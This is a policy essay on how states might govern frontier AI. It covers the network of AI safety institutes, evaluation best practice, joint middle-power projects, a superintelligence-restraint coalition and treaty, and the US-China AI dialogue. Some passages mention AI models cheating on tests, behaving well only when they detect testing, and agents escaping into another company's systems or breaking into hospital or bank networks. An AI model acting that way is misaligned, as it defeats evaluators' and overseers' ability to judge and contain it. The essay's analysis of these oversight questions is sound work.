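| Australia | Checked the English marking, proposed extra measures, translated and marked | Ran tests, read agents' records |
| Canada | Translated and marked | Read agents' records |
| European Union | No recorded role | Ran tests, read agents' records |
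| France | Supplied tasks and tools, tried another model and another judge prompt, translated and marked | No recorded role |
| Japan | Checked the English marking, translated and marked | No recorded role |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, translated and marked | Read agents' records |
| South Korea | Checked the English marking, varied temperature and model size, translated and marked | Read agents' records |

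For example, staff at the Kenyan institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and impersonation. They also wrote simulated tools for the agent, which imitated real services without affecting anything outside the test.

The institutes then translated the tasks and tools. This was difficult where code was involved, because a name changed in the task also had to change in the tool or the tool could stop working. Singapore ran the agents on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and recorded their reasoning, tool use and final answers. The two judges marked these records, and Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili versions. Singapore kept the judges' marks on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human markers.

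Kenya supplied fluent Kiswahili speakers and examples of fraud that a team elsewhere might not have thought of. Singapore supplied the software, marking guide and automatic calculation of results that all the participants needed. Neither country has a leading frontier developer. Small outside organisations could contribute too. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists five groups whose researchers helped Australia, including Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

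But an institute can contribute to a test without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew from marking answers in February to writing tasks in July, but there is no record that it ran a model in either exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the rules for marking them.

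National wealth does not fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may omit some of the smaller members' work, and that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise. Still, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya had no control over how the judges worked, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little power to correct them.

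More computing power would solve part of the problem. The Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated compute. Small evaluations need not be expensive. Adan and colleagues describe a South African project on African languages that used a university's own machines and rented cloud capacity, with no outside funding. However, more computers would not give Kenya a say in what counts as a failure. The researchers therefore recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise, including the scoring, with direct access to the models and the right to publish separately.

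In both 2025 exercises, Singapore's employees did much of the work that a common staff would have done, at Singapore's expense. The network can do without a common staff as long as some member is willing to do and pay for this work. No joint exercise has been published since July 2025.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The UK is coordinating the network in 2026. The members published their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when they met in Seoul in July. It advises third-party evaluators, who don't work for the developer and may or may not work for a government. It covers tests that software marks automatically, often with another model as judge, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests instead of writing new ones.

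An evaluator should first define exactly what the test should measure, then check that the test measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard for current models. The network also warns about contamination. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before.

On comparability, the document separates how evaluators mark answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators should always mark by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt each model differently to find the most it can do, because models respond differently to the same wording. Adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's ability is called capability elicitation.

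During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score improves may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. To prevent this, the document suggests splitting the question set three ways. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five questions, adjusts the prompts on roughly 70 to 80% of the set, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and with a very large set the evaluator can reserve more.

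Evaluators should also start with small trial runs, keep complete logs and, given the errors of 2025, compare a sample of the automatic marks with human ones. They should check the logs for signs that a model cheated, for example by finding the answers online. They should also check for signs that a model recognised that it was being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass without being safe.

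This is useful advice for a new testing team, but it leaves out much of what governments most want to know. The document does not cover agents in any depth, and it omits deliberate attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, and whether the model gives a person real help with a dangerous task. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

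UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will work on agents next. Three of the institutes have published papers on other gaps. Singapore's discusses how to test a complete system instead of only the model inside it, and France's discusses how to set priorities when money and time are short. Canada's argues for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

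### What the network does not do

The network has no emergency team and no inspectors with a right to enter data centres, and it does not continuously monitor models or computers. Its published work is almost entirely about evaluation. It can help a government judge a model it has been able to test, but it cannot establish whether a developer is secretly training a larger one.

OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face's systems in the same month as the Seoul meeting. The best-practice document advises evaluators to isolate test environments and switch off unneeded internet access, but mainly to prevent cheating. If an agent escapes anyway, the network has no procedure for containing it or deciding which institute should investigate.

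In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced cyber abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They think voluntary commitments by companies are not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The institutes could help without any change to their powers by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, which Adan, Guest and Araujo listed in 2024 among the things members could share at very low risk. A common definition would make a registry more useful, but it would not oblige anyone to report incidents.

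### Access to unreleased models

Most of the models the institutes tested in 2025 had open weights, so they did not need the developer's permission. Unreleased models are harder to access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test their models before and after release, but the agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The UK institute also has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The evaluation made many other countries keen to learn from the British testers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

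In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute their new models before release. Anthropic then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him saying that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

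Supporters can fairly point out that ordinary diplomacy restored access within weeks, whereas a treaty would have taken years to negotiate. But Kenya would have had less to bargain with than the UK, which has the best-funded testing agency of its kind and close ties with Washington. The case also shows that a company's consent is not enough to secure access when its own government objects.

Sharing results could reduce this dependence, because one institute could tell the others about a model they had not been able to test. Adan, Guest and Araujo favour some sharing but describe two drawbacks. Companies may be less willing to give an institute access to their models if it will pass on its findings, and governments may refuse to share results that bear on national security, such as a model's ability to assist a cyber attack. The three suggest using secure channels for sensitive results and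 sharing the most sensitive methods only within a smaller group of institutes that have existing intelligence ties. I think this would work for the UK and Australia, but it would probably leave Kenya and Singapore with the findings that matter least.

### Tiers, a secretariat and joint funding

The institutes' budgets are also very unequal. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed joint funding before the network's first meeting in 2024. It would pay for a secretariat and for working groups that include members with few resources. The network could then continue a project even if the member leading it lost interest or had its budget cut.

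They also proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to all shared resources. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, able to join working groups and use some of the resources. Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies could be observers, advising on particular projects without a formal role in decisions. Keeping companies in this tier is meant to prevent them from influencing the bodies that test their products.

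Tiers would let the network grow without giving every new member access to sensitive material. They could also reinforce the division that Adan and colleagues later found, because a country would need a well-resourced institute to get a vote and might need a vote to influence how the network spends its money. The two proposals would work better together, with part of the joint fund reserved for compute that smaller members control.

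China's absence is harder to remedy. A group of ten governments that excludes China cannot reassure anyone about Chinese models unless its institutes can test those models independently. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest admitting Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers, without bringing the Chinese government into the core group. The US government's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence makes even this difficult.

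A less direct route is through the United Nations. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and the backing of all 193 UN member states. This could bring Chinese scientists into discussions about what to measure and how. Chinese testers can already use the best-practice document and Moonshot, since both are public. But common methods would not require Beijing to share results or let foreigners test an unreleased Chinese model.

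The proposed secretariat would also be a very small step towards the common staff that supporters of this view want to avoid. Under the 2024 plan, the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other core members would take turns in the rest. After the events of September 2026, smaller members might object to a permanent position for a government that had just restricted another member's access. So far the network has no tiers and apparently no secretariat, and it still has its original ten members.

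## The case for middle powers pooling their strength first

A national institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over, and an inspector can enter a data centre only if the host government agrees. Even the UK lost access to a new Anthropic model for some weeks in the autumn of 2026 because the US government objected. Supporters of pooling conclude that middle powers need joint bargaining power before their testers, inspectors and instruments can achieve much.

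Advocates of pooling strength first have two ideas of how middle powers could gain leverage. Some want middle powers to build frontier models together, so that the leading AI powers have to deal with them as near-equals. Others want a coalition that would cut off trade and technology to anyone, including the United States and China, who tries to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). A country could hardly join both projects, because the second would ban the training runs that the first depends on.

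### Building a frontier model together

The fullest plan for jointly building advanced AI is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The Blueprint argues that a country without frontier AI is vulnerable whether or not it buys American or Chinese systems. If it buys them, the supplier can copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Open-weight models partly solve this problem, but the contributors expect security agencies to block their release once the models become dangerous enough.

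Abecassis and colleagues argue for sharing the work because of the cost of training. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same however many countries use the result, so countries can save by splitting the bill. They project that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They caution that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and other forecasts are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with their projection of $1.15 billion for that year.

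The members would pool four things:

- **Compute.** The European Union plans five "AI Gigafactories", which Abecassis and colleagues expect to hold at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Members would link these with existing public supercomputers.
- **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from somewhere else. The project would try to bring some of them home with high salaries and a public mission.
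- **Data.** Most training data is already public, so members would mainly share the cost of cleaning it and paying experts to label it. They could add data held by governments and domestic industries.
- **Money.** Members could contribute in proportion to their means, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They could also pay in computers, data or staff, and receive rights to use the models in return.

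Staff at a few core sites would do most of the work. Appointed managers would run the sites under the members' oversight, with enough freedom to act quickly.

Compute is the weakest part of the plan. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Five full Gigafactories would provide about half a million chips, and newer chips would each count as more than one H100. Even so, Europe's compute in 2027 would be closer to the US level in 2025 than to the US level in 2027. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to this infrastructure, enough for roughly two leading clusters at the price projected for 2027.

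The talent figure also needs care. It includes people who were born elsewhere but work for American companies, and who might be persuaded to return but aren't necessarily available now.

Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership would not need to match American spending if it made good technical bets, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier for less. They also argue that a project that fell short would still leave its members with trained staff, good datasets and infrastructure. But they acknowledge that only competitive models would remove the two vulnerabilities.

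The partnership would gain a say in safety. Its members would have a frontier model to bring to international negotiations, which would make it harder for the United States or China to set the rules alone. If the project became known for careful work, other developers might also have to improve their practices to keep their researchers. The members' own people would learn how frontier training works, which may be the most useful benefit for shared operations. Some of them could later become inspectors, who would otherwise have to come from American or Chinese companies.

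### The European capability club

*Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), is less ambitious. Published shortly before India's AI summit of February 2026, it calls on the EU to form a club with countries such as Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the UK. Members would jointly research alternatives to the current way of building AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world. Non-EU partners could use the Gigafactories if they paid a reasonable share and opened their own facilities to Europeans. The UK could offer its AI Research Resource, and Canada the computers it plans to build under its sovereign compute strategy. The club would also offer AI products to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese ones.

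This plan would be easier to start because a country could trade access to one facility without joining a single large organisation, but safety comes last. ECFR says that most middle powers are uninterested in governance and prefer innovation, citing Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach. Seven months later, leaders of 20 countries signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, so interest was greater than ECFR thought or had grown. But neither Japan nor India signed, and a club that needs both may never move from sharing computers to agreeing on safety rules.

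Others who want stronger middle powers advise against training frontier models at all. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks it would be very hard for these countries to catch up with the United States, and recommends that they build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors that powerful AI will need. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from a British defence institute, urges the UK and Canada to work together on putting AI to practical use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* suggests governments commit to buying from one another's companies, partly within US-led initiatives such as Pax Silica. These plans cost less than training a frontier model, but a government with a strong robotics industry would still know little about what such a model can do.

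LaForge and Orr's proposal to make market access conditional on safety tests is closer to what a shared operation needs. They would also have middle powers share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents. According to PYMNTS, they want a joint agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. A pooled laboratory could start work on open models while its members negotiated access to closed ones.

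### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, proposed the restraint plan for middle powers. The plan builds on an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy. Many countries would then have to attach themselves to one superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty after winning the AI race. Conjecture and ControlAI therefore want middle powers to act while they still have leverage, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

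States would sign the agreement, but it would take effect only once the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. That way, no country would have to confront a superpower while the group was still too small to have much influence. The population condition would be hard to meet, because the EU, Japan, the UK, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would also need India or several other populous countries.

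After that, members would follow common limits on AI development at home and accept verification. They would also apply common export controls on the hardware and software used for AI, and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition. This would give other countries a reason to join, since they would lose suppliers and customers by staying out.

The pressure would increase if an outsider continued dangerous research. The agreement would define a series of red lines, each with a penalty fixed in advance. Penalties would start with tighter export controls, then escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would apply each penalty at the same time, so a government that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its response across the whole group. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent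 to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Conjecture and ControlAI hope that matters would never get that far. As the coalition grew, each superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining first, and the last one outside would face isolation. They admit that this depends on timing, because a government that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

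### The draft treaty from MIRI

The coalition would still need rules to verify, and Conjecture and ControlAI point to a draft treaty that could supply them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. (This is David Abecassis; the Blueprint's first contributor is Adrien Abecassis.) Instead of starting with middle powers, the treaty would start with a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

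The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Training a new model | From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
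| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Linking AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are far below the frontier. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025. The Blueprint's partnership would therefore have to give up its main purpose to comply.

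The limits would need a large inspection system. Each government would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A developer planning a medium-sized run would submit its code, data and an estimate of the computing involved. Inspectors could read sensitive material on site but could not remove storage devices. They could also ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages, and the inspecting body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

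Separate rules would restrict research, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls threefold each year. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

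Two bodies would run the system. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget and approve short-notice inspections. Both countries would have to agree on any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its divisions would track chips and chip factories, check how chips are used, control research, collect intelligence and reports, and review models. It would also have legal and administrative staff. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and in an emergency could tighten the limits for thirty days without the Council's approval. Council members would fund the regular budget.

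Middle powers have a fairly small role in this design. MIRI's *Summary* says that representatives of every signatory would staff the research division, and any signatory could request a short-notice inspection. But every training run between the two main limits would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the Council. That possibility would give the Netherlands, for example, a reason to keep its leverage until the negotiations.

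Conjecture and ControlAI's proposal uses MIRI's fourth to ninth articles as a possible model for its rules, but those articles rely on American and Chinese inspectors. A coalition without either country would have to set up its own council and technical body, and train and pay its own inspectors. Most large training runs take place outside its territory, so the inspectors would have few to inspect at first and might spend their first years counting chips in countries that don't intend to build superintelligence.

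MIRI's approach to outsiders is similar to the middle-power plan. An earlier version of the draft, *Article XII*, lists trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to try before harsher action, except in emergencies. Members could then use targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and the Council would review whether each operation was necessary and proportionate. MIRI also proposes inducements, including use of the coalition's computers for approved purposes and financial help for poorer members.

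### Chip machines as leverage

Pressure on the leaders works only if the coalition can withhold something they cannot get elsewhere. The best candidate is chip-making equipment. As MIRI explains, only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the leading AI processors, in only a couple of plants, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three main suppliers of the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. China is trying to replicate every stage, but its progress is slow. Chatham House recommends this kind of specialisation to middle powers in general, since a state that dominates one part of the supply chain has influence without competing in all of it.

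For now, neither superpower could easily replace ASML, but this gives middle powers less leverage than it seems. MIRI's conclusion that outsiders could not produce the best AI hardware applies to a coalition that includes China, the United States and their close allies. A coalition of middle powers would not include the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and make some of the memory. The Blueprint concedes in its notes that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-made processors. If the Dutch government stopped exports of machines, Washington could stop exports of chips to Europe, which would leave the Gigafactories empty.

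A ban on new machines would also be slow to have an effect, because the chips already in American data centres and the machines already in Taiwanese factories would keep working. MIRI expects the hardware of countries outside its coalition to wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years, and a government that thought superintelligence was two years away might wait. The ban would therefore work best if imposed well before a crisis, when governments are least willing to impose it.

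The countries with the leverage may not join. Whether the middle-power agreement takes effect depends on its members' population and economic output, so it could take effect without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan. Taiwan is an especially difficult case because of its contested status and its dependence on American protection. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. An arrangement that includes the United States seems unlikely to help a coalition acting against Washington.

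The cost of an embargo would fall on the seller first. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal". The other members would at least have to compensate the Dutch for ASML's lost sales.

### What a joint project would do to impartiality

A joint frontier project would also weaken the claim that middle powers make good inspectors because they have no developer of their own to favour. Its members would own a competitor to OpenAI and DeepSeek that could use any secrets their inspectors picked up.

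Abecassis and colleagues point out that the project would not have to pursue short-term profit, and that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. These are reasons to expect the project to behave better than a private company, but they would probably not persuade a Chinese official to let the project's staff into a data centre.

Countries could get around this by dividing the roles. The Blueprint allows for different levels of participation, from founding members to research partners, so some countries, perhaps Australia, could stay out of the project and supply inspectors while others, such as France and Germany, trained models. The inspecting countries would then gain little of the bargaining power the project was meant to create, unless the countries building models agreed to use it on their behalf.

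*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a deal is easier while the United States and China lead in AI and can each bring in their allies. If development spreads to more places, a deal has to satisfy more parties. A successful joint project among middle powers would make a deal harder by adding a party, although a single bloc would be easier to negotiate with than several national developers.

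### Retaliation and defection

Leicht mainly objects that the restraint plan has no way out once it begins and offers large rewards to any member that defects. Washington could target members individually, offering one government cheaper chips or better access to models and threatening another with tariffs. He adds that open talk of using foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies has already made the US government more hostile to international agreements.

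One of the plan's drafters has conceded that the first version does not deal with this kind of bilateral pressure, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. The drafter also thinks that harsher economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent. That is hard to believe when both superpowers have nuclear weapons, and heavy penalties for leaving could deter countries from joining.

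The drafter's better answer is that the plan requires governments to be deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger that one superpower dominates everyone else. *The Closing Window* makes a similar point about enforcement in general, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish violations. But the plan was designed to avoid waiting for the United States and China to take the danger seriously, and under this requirement it would still have to wait for India, Japan and the Netherlands to do so.

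Leicht would have middle powers pursue their own interests first, by defending themselves against misuse of AI and protecting their economies. He allows that if this made them strong, they might one day influence how others develop AI. His order of priorities is close to the Blueprint's, but he does not commit them to a joint frontier model.

### The doubts in Ottawa

Canada has been among the most vocal supporters of middle-power cooperation since Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech at Davos in January 2026. In June, policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss what such cooperation could achieve, under a rule that prevents reporters from identifying speakers. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser argued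 that Canada needed a coalition because it lacked the means to make such a demand, and complained that the Davos speech had led to little meaningful follow-up.

Another speaker, a policy advocate, was more hopeful. After a trip to California, the advocate reported that people working on frontier models at several companies were worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to step in, because they did not consider the US government reliable. Their support could matter if they pressed their companies to admit outside testers. But in the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

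As a follow-up, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September. On 13 October Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security. The text, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), lists work on compatible standards, information sharing through existing intelligence channels, and regular exchanges on how to evaluate models. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership would let them pool some of their expertise, but it gives neither government anything to withhold from a developer that refuses to be tested.

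## The case for leadership by the states and companies at the frontier

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a Norwegian hospital. Norwegian engineers can disconnect the hospital, but if the agent runs on a company's servers in California, only that company can switch it off and read the logs that show where else it went. Norway's government could only ask the company to do this, although the US government could probably order it to. Supporters of leadership by the frontier states and companies argue from cases like this that, because the United States, China and a few companies hold the models, the records and the power to stop a system, a shared operation can work only if they lead it and others join on agreed terms.

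The other three approaches all eventually need something from these leaders, whether permission to inspect, models to test or American chips.

The argument is strongest for models that a developer runs on computers it controls. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more power to stop the model than a middle power such as Norway does.

### The coalition proposed at the G7

The heads of the leading companies made the case at a closed-door lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set the ground rules for AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate against cyber attacks and bioterrorism, arrange structured access to frontier models (access under agreed conditions),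 and trade chips and critical components without China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and impartially analyse capabilities and risks. InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026), a Greek report, adds that Hassabis and Altman proposed a technical standards body and an evaluation forum led by the United States.

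Partners would contribute mainly by adopting the common standards and keeping chips and components away from China. The restrictions on China would be expensive for a country that sells chip-making equipment there, but would cost a country without a chip industry almost nothing.

In return, partners could expect better access to American models. The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for this purpose, open to countries or companies, so a smaller company might qualify. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the scheme aims to help partners build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists the heads of Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia among those due to attend the lunch, but none of the reported proposals gave these companies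 a particular role.

Safety was only one of the coalition's purposes, alongside trade and competition with China. Using a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software is valuable, but it does not show whether the model itself is safe. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, and the lunch produced no binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

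Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that non-US leaders in the room accepted that the United States could take the lead on standards. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed. On his way to the summit, Carney had told reporters that Canada needed to "build out and diversify", and he said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". A government can expect the United States to lead on standards and still want a second supplier.

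Anthropic had just suspended two models under a US order, which gave the leaders reason to worry about losing access. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told Chan that countries cut off from advanced models "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, argued that democracies need these models to protect critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom.

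French President Emmanuel Macron thought Washington's own interests would protect its partners, because nobody would pay for American models that might be shut off at any moment. This is a reasonable argument about ordinary commerce, but the US government had just accepted a large commercial cost for national security. Three months later, even the British testing institute lost access to a new model for some weeks. A trusted partner would need to know when Washington could withdraw access and how much notice it would give. The scheme was still only under discussion when the summit ended.

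### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A coalition without China can do little about Chinese models, so the US and Chinese governments also deal with each other directly. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents.

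The United States and China even use different names for the technology. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls it "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's announcement, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still calls it artificial intelligence.

The incident channel comes closest to a shared operation of all the arrangements the leaders made or proposed in 2026. If an agent escaped from an American company and entered a Chinese electricity network, an early call might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But the two sides would need to agree in advance on what justifies a call and what the caller should disclose. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that neither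 point was clear and that the channel had no starting date. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would let American officials compare testing practices directly with China, which they cannot do through the network of national institutes. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri also proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system.

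Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that neither side would launch a major military operation without a person involved.

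This promise would be very hard to verify. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Requiring a human to be involved would not prevent this, because an officer could approve every recommendation within seconds.

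UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Middle powers are not part of this arrangement, and neither government has asked them to contribute. They would benefit if the channel prevented a conflict, but they would not receive its alerts. An escaped agent could break into a Brazilian bank's systems as easily as a Chinese bank's, and Brazil would have to find the right official in Washington on its own. China does not claim that the dialogue is enough for other countries. When a reporter asked about this in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with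 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### China's offer to other countries

China also has a proposal for leading other states. At the November 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

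Xi's offers in 2026 were more practical. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing states build their own capabilities. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes these as alternatives to costly or proprietary Western systems. The offers are mainly about development and access, and safety is secondary.

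A developing country might prefer this offer to a place among Washington's trusted partners. If it downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no foreign government can switch that model off. A country that only rented models through the shared cloud platform could still lose access. But nobody else can switch off a downloaded model in an emergency, so China gives up some of the control that makes frontier leadership attractive for safety when it promotes open models.

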